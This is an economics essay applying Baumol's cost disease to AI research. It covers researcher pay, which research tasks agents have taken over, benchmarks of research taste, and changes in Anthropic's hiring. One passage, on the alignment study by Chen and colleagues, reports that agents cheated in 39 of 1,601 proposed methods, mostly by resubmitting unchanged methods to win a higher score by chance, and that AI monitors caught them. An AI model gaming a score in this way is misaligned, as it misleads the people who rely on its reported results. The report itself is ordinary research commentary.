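Baumol divides economic activities into two groups. In manufacturing and similar work, inventions and machinery keep raising output per hour of labour. In teaching, live music and similar work they barely do, because the labour is itself what people pay for. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it. But a half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and listeners would object to attempts to reduce it.

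Employers in both groups hire from the same workforce, so the wages they pay rise together in the long run. If watch factories double both output per worker and pay, each watch costs as much to make as before. An orchestra has to match that raise, or its players will eventually leave, but it gives no more concerts than before, so each concert costs twice as much.

Take an economy of 100 workers, each of whom can make one watch or give one solo concert a week. Labour is the only cost, and people want as many concerts as watches, whatever the price. Workers then become faster at making watches, while a concert takes as much labour as before.

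| Watches per worker per week | Cost of a concert, in watches | Concerts' share of all costs | Weekly output of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 91% | 91 |
| 100 | 100 | 99% | 99 |

As concerts take up nearly all of the economy's costs, growth slows. The first doubling of watches per worker raises total output by a third, but going from 10 to 100 raises it by only 9%. Output can never reach 100 of each, because giving 100 concerts would leave nobody to make watches. Baumol's formula for the growth rate is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is the rate of improvement in the progressive sector, t is time and K depends on the mix of products. In this example K is 1, so growth starts at half of r and falls towards zero.

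The example assumes that people are unwilling to give up concerts. A stagnant product takes a growing share of costs only if people refuse to go without it. Baumol expected the output of some stagnant products to shrink or disappear instead, as stately homes largely had, but he expected education to keep absorbing money because families went on paying for it.

### Research and its weak links

Baumol later applied the argument to computers in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, which describes writing software and some kinds of research as close to handicrafts. As hardware became cheap during the 1970s, the human share of computing budgets rose from perhaps 20% to about 80%, if the estimates are right.

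Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the argument to research. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, research consists of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and earlier discoveries affect how easy later ones are. If machines take over some of the tasks and then keep growing more plentiful, the output of new ideas eventually becomes proportional to the number of researchers. One round of automation therefore raises research output, but the long-run growth rate of that output returns to its old level unless earlier discoveries make later ones very much easier.

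If automation instead continues indefinitely, with machines taking over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. With ρ = −1, its effective research effort then grows by about 23% a year. Aghion and colleagues also simulate a whole economy in which automation continues until people do almost none of the tasks. Labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

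Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, compare this picture with American economic history. They call tasks that hold back the others "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, or a ρ of about −2.3. At that value, automating 80% of a research group's tasks and moving everyone to the remaining 20% would raise output at most tenfold, compared with 25-fold at ρ = −1.

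Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Improving the machines that do already automated tasks soon adds little, because the remaining tasks, the weak links, limit output. The 87% is a rough number because they measured which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

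They also point to computers, whose share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has grown enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to slow the economic effects of AI for decades. If automation continues at its historical pace, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come much sooner and forecasts growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Both forecasts are compatible with weak links but differ over how soon machines will take over those tasks.

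### The value of one more hour of judgement

Charles Jones, a co-author of both papers, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

In a hypothetical lab, research needs equal parts of code and judgement, with ρ = −1. Code, judgement and output all start at 1, and the supply of judgement is fixed. At first, 1% more judgement would raise output by 0.5%. After agents make code ten times as plentiful, output is 1.8, and 1% more judgement would raise it by 0.9%. An extra hour of judgement now yields 3.3 times as much research as it did at the start, while an extra unit of code yields about a thirtieth as much.

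Judgement has thus become 100 times as valuable as code, and that ratio can rise without limit. But even with unlimited code, an extra hour of judgement would yield at most four times as much research as at the start. If researchers' pay rose tenfold in this example, cheap code could explain only part of the rise. The rest would have to come from agents taking over more kinds of task, or from a given amount of research becoming worth more money.

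### When a high cost becomes a speed limit

A rise in judgement's share of cost does not by itself slow research. A lab that spends 91% of its budget on judgement can still double its output by doubling its budget, if it can hire people at the going rate. Growth fades in the watch economy because the number of workers is fixed at 100. Baumol states the same condition explicitly, writing that the growth rate approaches zero if the total labour force stays constant.

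In the 1970s, spending on people grew to a much larger share of computing budgets, but the supply of people didn't limit computing because companies could train and hire more of them. By 1980, more than 45% of American workers did some kind of information work, according to figures in Baumol's essay.

Researchers' time limits AI research when higher pay no longer adds hours. If only a few hundred people can plan a large training run, a higher offer moves one of them from one company to another. The company that hires them can speed up, but the field has the same total number of hours. Training more people would relieve the shortage, but slowly if the skill takes years to learn.

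A shortage of researchers' time doesn't always raise their pay, so pay is an imperfect guide to where research is held up. If one research director on a fixed salary approves every large experiment, experiments may wait for approval while the payroll stays the same.

### What researchers' pay can show

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year. The average is based on the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter, but the company was growing fast. If it grew at a steady pace from the end of 2024, it had about 4,700 employees on average during the quarter, and each cost about $120,000 a month.

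The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* that a large part of this total is shares rather than cash. The average also covers salespeople and lawyers, so it does not measure what researchers earn.

Reliable figures for individual researchers are scarce. Kabir writes that competition has pushed total annual pay for top AI specialists into seven figures. In the most extreme case, Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left in September 2026 after one year. Large packages usually pay out over several years and often depend on targets, so the researcher may have received far less.

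Cost disease predicts high pay for people whose work agents cannot do, but several other things would produce it too, most obviously competition between companies. Cost disease works partly through competition, since orchestras raise wages only because their players could leave. A lab with no rivals could keep most of the value of its researchers' judgement. But competition can also raise pay without automation, when several well-funded companies want the same few people.

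The timing of the Meta offer suggests competition of this second kind. The researcher must have joined around September 2025, and Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. Agents could already write a lot of code in 2025, but they had not yet made most research cheap, so they are unlikely to explain a billion-dollar package.

Large computing budgets are a better explanation for pay on that scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If better research decisions made that computing 1% more useful, the gain would be worth $8 billion, more than the $6.8 billion annual cost of the whole staff at the third-quarter rate. As in Baumol's argument, human judgement becomes more valuable because of the machines around it, but this explanation doesn't require agents to do any research or the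 machines to be cheap.

Rising share prices also inflate pay. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's paper loss of $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to the rising value of its stock, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Under American accounting rules, a company normally values a share grant on the day it is made and spreads that cost over the years the employee takes to earn it. If the shares then rise, employees get richer but the reported cost of their old grants stays the same. New grants cost more unless the company hands out fewer shares. Even the value on the grant date was an estimate for Anthropic, because its shares had no public market before the planned offering, as its filing notes.

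A rise in one company's share price can then raise pay across the industry, even if nobody's judgement has become more useful. Researchers who resign lose any shares that have not yet vested, so if those shares have tripled in value, a rival has to offer enough to make up for the loss.

High pay may also reflect the value of secrets. A researcher who changes employer knows which experiments failed at the old company, and this knowledge could save the new one months of computing. Its value falls as methods change, and the new employer needs to pay for it only once. If companies were mainly paying for secrets, the largest pay packages would go to people who had recently left a rival, whereas cost disease should also raise the pay of people who stay. The two explanations are still hard to separate, because a company may pay its own staff more to keep them from taking its secrets elsewhere.

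A fairer test would compare people within the same company. If cost disease is at work, then as agents take over coding, pay should rise faster for those who choose experiments and judge results than for those who mostly write code, and companies should increasingly prefer senior hires. A company-wide average can't show this difference in pay growth, so Anthropic's $1.7 billion is consistent with cost disease but only weak evidence for it.

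### Does Anthropic spend more on AI than on people?

Reports in November 2026 appeared to show costs shifting the other way, from people to machines. The German news item *KI vor Menschen?* (2026) says that Anthropic pays more for Claude than for its workforce, "at least on paper", and attributes this to an accounting trick.

The comparison in Anthropic's filing is narrower. Anthropic valued its employees' use of Claude at the prices customers pay (Neely, 2026, *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*). In April 2026, the monthly value exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, for the first time.

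Leaving shares out of the cost of staff probably no longer matters. The value of internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, roughly doubling every month. If growth was steady, the September value was about thirty times the April value. Unless nearly all the growth came before April, the September value would have exceeded the full cost of staff, including shares.

The prices matter more, because Anthropic does not pay the list price for its own model. Its real cost is the chips, electricity and other resources the work uses, and Neely points out that the filing does not reveal this cost. The figures therefore show that internal use has grown enormously, but not that Anthropic spends more on its agents than on its people.

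Even if it did, the argument about human hours could still be right. Suppose a project has ten tasks. A person can do each one in an hour for $100, or an agent can do it with $20 of computing.

- When agents do two of the tasks, the project costs $840, and people account for 95% of the cost.
- When agents do eight, it costs $360, and people account for 56%.
- If agents then take over nothing more but their cost falls to $2 per task, the project costs $216, and the human share is back up to 93%.

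The project needs people in all three cases. People's share of the cost falls while agents are taking over new tasks and rises when agents only get cheaper at the tasks they already do. Aghion and colleagues describe the same opposing effects of the spread of automation and the falling price of what it produces. These effects may explain why computers' share of business income rose in the 1990s and fell afterwards.

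A falling human share of research spending would count against the argument if agents took over no new tasks, their real cost per task fell, and companies still spent a growing part of their research budgets on them. That would mean an elasticity of substitution above 1, with labs replacing human judgement with cheaper agent work. This was not the case at Anthropic in 2026, because its agents were taking over new research work. When agents are taking over new work, a falling human share suggests that the remaining human work is shrinking, which affects how long human researchers remain the limiting input.

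The $800 billion of computing commitments is harder to reconcile with cost disease. Much of that computing will serve customers, but some will run experiments. A plentiful input should take up a small and shrinking share of the budget, as watches do in Baumol's economy. At these prices, computing power for experiments is not plentiful, though agent labour may be.

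## Which research tasks people still do

Agents took over new research work throughout 2026, so any list of what is left for people goes out of date quickly. In late 2026 the division of labour at the leading companies looked roughly like this:

| Task | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Nearly all of it | Steer long tasks |
| Running a specified experiment | Nearly all of it | Step in when something unusual breaks |
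| Choosing the next experiment | Much of it, if progress has a score | Most of it, if the goal is vague |
| Judging results | Tabulate, compare and draft conclusions | Decide whether a result is real and matters |
| Setting direction | Suggest ideas | Choose problems and define success |
| Approving | Check experiments against fixed rules | Commit large amounts of computing power |
| Coordinating | Share results with other agents | Settle priorities between teams |

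Coding and running specified experiments now take little human time. The other five are the unautomated tasks, although agents do part of each.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". This is a judgement about whole jobs, and a model can do most of the tasks in a job while still being far from replacing the person who holds it.

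### Work with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up 52-fold, but the comparison between the researcher and the models is still fair because they started from the same code.

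Agents are also good at diagnosing faults. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this work would normally take two to three days.

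In both examples the agent could tell when it had succeeded, because the code ran faster or the jobs stopped crashing.

### Choosing experiments

Testing how well a model chooses experiments is harder, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Anthropic's next-step test avoids this problem by using finished sessions on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. The best April 2026 model won 64% of the comparisons where the researcher had taken a detour, but models won only about 20% where the researcher had chosen well.

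The gap between 64% and 20% comes largely from how Anthropic selected the moments. When a researcher is known to have made a mistake, almost any sensible alternative looks better. Even a second researcher of equal skill would usually win if the test used only moments where the first had gone wrong. The moments where the researcher made a good choice have the opposite bias, because they leave little room for improvement.

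A rough calculation combines the two results. If a share *p* of a researcher's moves are detours and the rest are strong, the April model's proposals would win this often:

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This reaches one half only when *p* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to take a detour at about two moments in three for the model to match them over a whole session. The calculation is crude because many real moments are neither detours nor strong moves, but it suggests that in April 2026 researchers still chose next steps better than the model overall. Both models faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% for the best November 2025 model to 64% is more informative than either figure alone.

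Agents have done better on projects where every experiment returns a score. In Anthropic's trial on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, agents far outperformed two researchers. The agents shared their findings with each other and could see after each experiment whether they had made progress.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a second model writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training text and making models resist attacks. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding model and had the same limit of 40 hours on one chip, but designed their experiments without AI help.

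The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed about 43% as much computing time as the best expert attempt on each task to reach the same score, which makes it 2.3 times as efficient. The uncertainty in that estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

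These results measure how quickly a given score is reached. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried four of the tasks with the scoring method hidden, which is closer to ordinary research, where people have to build their own measure of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't see it either. Still, this is close to a direct test of whether agents depend on a score, and they appear to depend on it heavily.

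### What happens when people supply the ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared agents with people at fixing known faults of AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Teams of five agents tried to train each of ten faults out of a small open model. The score for each fault came from three to five benchmarks, and the agents could test an idea with about half an hour of training on one chip. 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults, each working for up to eight hours.

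The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly luck. The experiment therefore shows the value of repeated trial and error more clearly than it shows that agents have better ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

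But they also found that agents did about as well when choosing their own direction as when starting from a researcher's idea, with 30 runs of each. The agents had already read the research literature, so a single human suggestion may have added little to what they knew.

The choice of benchmarks mattered more. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests. People had selected and checked several benchmarks for each fault. Without that work, the agents would have put the same effort into finding methods that solved the wrong problem.

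### Judging results

Jaffe and Sherburn conclude from the transcripts they reviewed that models are worse than experts at deciding whether a result is significant. If a score rises from 0.80 to 0.81, for example, the change may be progress or chance. In the strongest human attempts on TasteVal, experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

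A company could correct part of this by instructing its agents to repeat important runs, though this would use more computing power. Surprising results are harder to handle with rules. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that labs can hand "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can check the result, to AI, and that this would free researchers to interpret surprising results, design new metrics and decide which metrics are worth raising.

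Someone also has to notice when a good score is undeserved. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. AI monitors caught these cases, so agents already do some of this judging when the rules are clear.

### Deciding what is worth doing

In all of these experiments, a person had chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to that choice, picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

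Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. A model guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model barely did better than chance, and none of the other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested clearly did.

The human result of 77% is also weaker than it looks. It applies to the clearest cases, after researchers had discussed them, and the models had no such discussion. Before the discussions, and regardless of confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour for discussion.

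The labels are also the researchers' opinions, so a model that picked the proposal most likely to succeed would be marked wrong wherever the researchers were wrong. Baig and colleagues therefore measured whether models share the taste of fairly junior safety researchers, which is weaker evidence about whether models can recognise good research.

Part of the models' difficulty may be easy to fix. Each proposal responded to a research question. People and models were both instructed not to focus on how well the proposal answered that question, but the models did. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

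In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most working researchers would probably also fail to pick better questions than a leading scholar.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches, perhaps because broad directions are easy to extrapolate from the previous year's papers. Proposals scored higher the more they resembled what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

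Across these studies, models do best when they can try something and see a score, and worst when they must decide in advance what is worth the effort. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same split in everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, so it is most useful to people who can set up the work so that it doesn't require wisdom.

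### Approving and coordinating

People may keep approving research even if agents could do it equally well. A large training run commits so much computing power that a company wants somebody to answer for the decision. AI has begun to handle smaller approvals. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a Claude monitor read the code for each method and had to approve it before training could start. It checked for specific violations, such as using benchmark data, and did not have to decide whether the method was worth trying.

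Coordination has moved in a similar way. The five agents working on each fault posted their results to a shared forum and a leaderboard. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%, though each setup was run only once. A leaderboard can coordinate agents that are working to raise the same score, but it can't settle whether one team's work on reasoning should get more chips than another team's work on training data, because the two teams have no common score.

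People face such choices more often when agents make the work itself easier to do. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. None of the benchmarks above tests how well a model would make these choices for a whole company.

### Can AI learn research taste?

Anthropic presents two views on whether models will acquire research taste, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The first is that choosing problems is the part of research that matters most, and training on more data with more computing power may not give models that judgement. The second is that models will acquire taste as they have other skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

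Rapid progress on TasteVal supports the second view, at least for experiment design. Jaffe and Sherburn add that companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill, so it could improve faster once they do. The TASTE results support the first view. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at agent tasks when Baig and colleagues tested them, but both scored near chance. Models have evidently improved in general without gaining this kind of judgement, although Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up.

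Models may be better at choosing small experiments than research directions because they can be trained on more feedback. A company can learn within hours whether a small experiment was a good choice, and it can generate thousands of such examples to train on. A research direction may take a year to evaluate, and the company rarely finds out what the alternatives would have yielded. It could train models on experts' preferences or on which ideas researchers later published, but both would mainly teach a model to choose as researchers already do. That might be enough to automate ordinary decisions about priorities, but it is less likely to produce the rare good choice that most experts would have rejected.

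Models' lack of originality is weak evidence that they have no taste, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but they found none among the human submissions either. Tasks that last 40 chip-hours may not require invention.

"Research taste" therefore covers skills at which models are improving at different rates. Models can already match experts at choosing experiments when there is a clear score, but they choose problems at close to chance on the one benchmark that compares their choices between proposals with researchers' choices. If choosing problems remains a human task, its effect on the pace of research depends on how much time it takes. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If agents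 did everything else and all researchers moved to setting direction, research could go at most about 11 times as fast as before if direction-setting were 9% of the work, or 100 times as fast if it were 1%. These limits assume that agents' work cannot substitute for human direction and that each project needs no more direction than before. They would be lower if researchers had to sift through many more proposals to find one worth pursuing.

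## How the mix of jobs at AI companies changed from 2024 to 2026

If agents take over coding and running experiments while people still do the choosing and judging, AI companies should want more people with good judgement and fewer who mainly carry out instructions. Anthropic's staff records allow a partial test of this prediction.

### Work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and logs from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and got 50% more done because of it. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

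Respondents gave the 2024 figures from memory, and people judge their own productivity poorly. METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. Anthropic also recruited respondents through internal channels and direct outreach, which may have favoured keen users. However, the survey results are consistent with the number of code changes merged per engineer per day, which rose 67% after the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code.

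Even so, people supervised most of the work closely. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from 10 six months earlier. Engineers handed over work that was easy to check, dull or unimportant, and kept high-level design for themselves. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, so that share did not replace work that Anthropic would have hired somebody to do.

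### How Anthropic studied its own staff

For the October 2026 workforce study, Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records with logs of agent use, output counts for particular jobs, a staff survey, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards on job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees to help explain the numbers. The researchers think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers because it has reorganised its work so thoroughly around AI.

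Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual one. Its employees build the product they use, get new models early and are under pressure to use them. Anthropic published totals and charts but no underlying data, as *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* points out, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, quotes the Yale social scientist Julián Posada, who thinks the study reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares and notes that no outside auditor assessed it. His criticism gives more reason to doubt the study's explanations than its headcounts. A company about to go public gains if investors believe that its product replaces labour, but it has little to gain from misreporting how many junior engineers it employs.

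The study compares the output of engineers who adopted agents with that of colleagues who did not, though this comparison is imperfect because the engineers chose when to start. The evidence on hiring is weaker because the figures only track Anthropic over time, without comparing it to a similar company that did not use agents.

### Fewer juniors among technical hires

From early 2025 to mid-2026, the junior share of staff in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. Among new technical hires, it fell from 27% to 9%. By June 2026, junior positions made up 6% of the technical jobs the company advertised, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. That suggests a further fall in the junior share of hires, although one advertisement can fill several junior posts.

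These are shares of a company that roughly tripled in size within a year. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, notes that technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms. The number of junior technical staff probably grew as well. If the whole company grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total over the period below, the numbers look roughly like this:

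| | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,200 | 4,100 |
| Technical staff | 730 | 2,300 |
| Junior technical staff | 150 | 320 |
| Other technical staff | 580 | 2,000 |

By these estimates, Anthropic doubled its junior technical staff and more than tripled the rest, so juniors account for only about 11% of the increase. But the junior share of new hires started at 27% and ended at 9%, so it probably averaged more than 11%. If so, some juniors must have left or, more likely at a company growing this fast, been promoted. The fall in the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14% therefore partly reflects juniors becoming senior, and the hiring figures are a better guide to what the company wanted.

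Anthropic may also have hired fewer juniors in absolute terms by mid-2026. Juniors' share of technical hires had fallen to a third of its earlier level, so total technical hiring would have had to triple to keep the number of junior hires constant.

According to managers, teams in core technical departments began in January 2026 to discuss needing fewer juniors. These teams used Claude most heavily and had found that they could leave more of the coding and bug-finding to it. One employee told Wilmers and colleagues that the gain for performance engineers, who make code run faster, almost overnight changed whom the company was looking for. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior technical hiring a lower priority.

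Anthropic surveyed its managers that month, and a majority said that AI had led them to hire for different skills. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, according to the study as quoted by Token Runner. These managers may have meant that they were hiring fewer people than before, or fewer than they would otherwise have hired as the company grew. Only the second reading fits easily with the continued growth in technical hiring.

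### What interviewers look for

Wilmers and colleagues used an automatic classifier to count the skills that interviewers mentioned in Anthropic's scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024. They report that interviewers for technical jobs came to mention autonomy and judgement more often, and expertise in a particular field and skill at implementation less often. The share of evaluations that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15% in technical hiring and from about 7% to about 28% in other departments.

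One hiring manager expected models to stay better in some fields than in others, and so wanted people who could move between fields. On that view, relying on deep knowledge of one field is risky because the next model may be strong in it.

The scorecards don't show that Anthropic became choosier about judgement at any given level of seniority. Interviewers write more about judgement when they assess a candidate with ten years of experience than when they assess a recent graduate. Since the company was hiring fewer graduates, mentions of judgement would have risen even if interviewers had kept the same standards. Comparing scorecards for candidates at the same level would separate the effect of seniority from any change in standards.

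### Returns on intuition

The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does that work. The headline overstates the change, since juniors still made up 9% of technical hires.

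If a senior researcher's ideas work one time in four and a junior's work one time in ten, testing ten ideas a month gives the senior 2.5 successes and the junior 1. If agents let each of them test a hundred, the senior gets 25 and the junior 10. The gap grows from 1.5 successes a month to 15 without either becoming a better judge of ideas, so the company can afford to pay much more for the senior.

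Clark's argument fits open-ended research, where each success adds something, better than the search for a single fix. If a company needs only one working method, a junior who can run a hundred tests will almost certainly find it, and being able to run so many makes intuition less valuable. The argument also depends on the senior researcher having a hundred ideas worth testing.

Scarce computing power could also lead a company to prefer experienced researchers. If its chips allow only ten large experiments a month, each bad choice wastes a tenth of them, so the company would pay for good intuition even if it had plenty of researchers. A preference for experienced people therefore shows that good choices are valuable, but not whether research is limited by the people who make those choices or by the machines that test them.

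### Other reasons for the change

Some of the change at Anthropic has little to do with automated research. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the company, mainly because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes this to the normal growth of business departments as a company expands, and also to coding tools that let non-technical staff write their own software. If the second reason is right, some engineering now happens outside the technical departments, and the fall in their share overstates the move away from technical work.

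Commercial growth cannot directly explain the fall in junior technical hiring, because that measure does not count salespeople. Anthropic's growing wealth and reputation might explain it, since experienced engineers who would have turned down a small start-up in 2024 may have been glad to join one of the world's most valuable AI companies in 2026. A company that triples in a year also needs people who can lead new teams immediately, and has little time to train beginners.

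But those pressures should affect most departments, and the junior share barely changed in non-technical ones. In mid-2026 juniors still made up 26% of non-technical hires and 25% of non-technical staff. Wilmers and colleagues also found that, inside the company, junior numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. Neither comparison is conclusive. For example, experienced engineers may have been easier to attract than experienced accountants. Together with the managers' explanations, though, these comparisons make AI the most likely cause of much of the fall.

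The timing suggests that AI is a more likely cause of the later part of the decline than of the earlier part. Junior job advertisements dropped most sharply after December 2025, and managers began discussing the change the following month. Before then, most engineers could fully delegate only a small part of their work to AI, so ordinary growth may explain more of any earlier decline.

Wilmers and colleagues also report that Anthropic, in its fifth year, earned two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google did in 2003 or Meta in 2009, after adjusting for inflation. This is consistent with agents letting a company grow with fewer people. It could also reflect heavy spending on chips to serve each customer, because computing can bring in revenue without adding staff.

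The fall in junior hiring is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim that human hours limit research. If *any* researcher's time were the limiting input, managers would be trying to hire at every level, but a third of machine-learning managers are hiring less because of AI. The pattern makes more sense if agents replace the work of junior staff and make experienced staff more valuable. Research would then be limited by a shortage of people with good judgement, rather than of researchers in general.

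Anthropic's records cannot show whether the same shift has happened at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Total headcounts, such as the about 8,000 people OpenAI reportedly plans to employ, don't show this either, because a company could reach the same total with any mix of juniors, senior researchers and salespeople. A comparison would need each company's hires or job advertisements sorted by level and department, along with any changes in how it defines those levels.

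There are signs of a similar pattern among companies that buy AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. However, these businesses are Anthropic's customers, and three of the workforce study's four researchers also ran the interviews, so this is not independent confirmation.

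### Where senior researchers come from

Today's senior researchers mostly learned by doing work that companies now give to agents. If companies stop hiring juniors, they may later run short of the experienced people they now prefer. In the Guardian article that Bot Mutiny summarises, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls it "shortsighted" to hire fewer entry-level workers while shifting software development to AI.

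Anthropic could not have met its demand for senior technical staff through promotion alone. If a junior takes four years to become senior, promotions would increase the company's senior technical staff by about 7% a year with the staff mix of early 2025, and by about 4% with the mix of mid-2026. The company more than tripled its senior technical staff in about fifteen months, mostly by hiring people whom other companies and universities had trained.

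A company that pays to train a junior employee can lose that person to a rival just as the employee becomes productive. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and if they all do, experienced people become scarce across the industry.

American payroll data suggest that other employers are cutting back too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After they allowed for changes affecting whole firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assists with it, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

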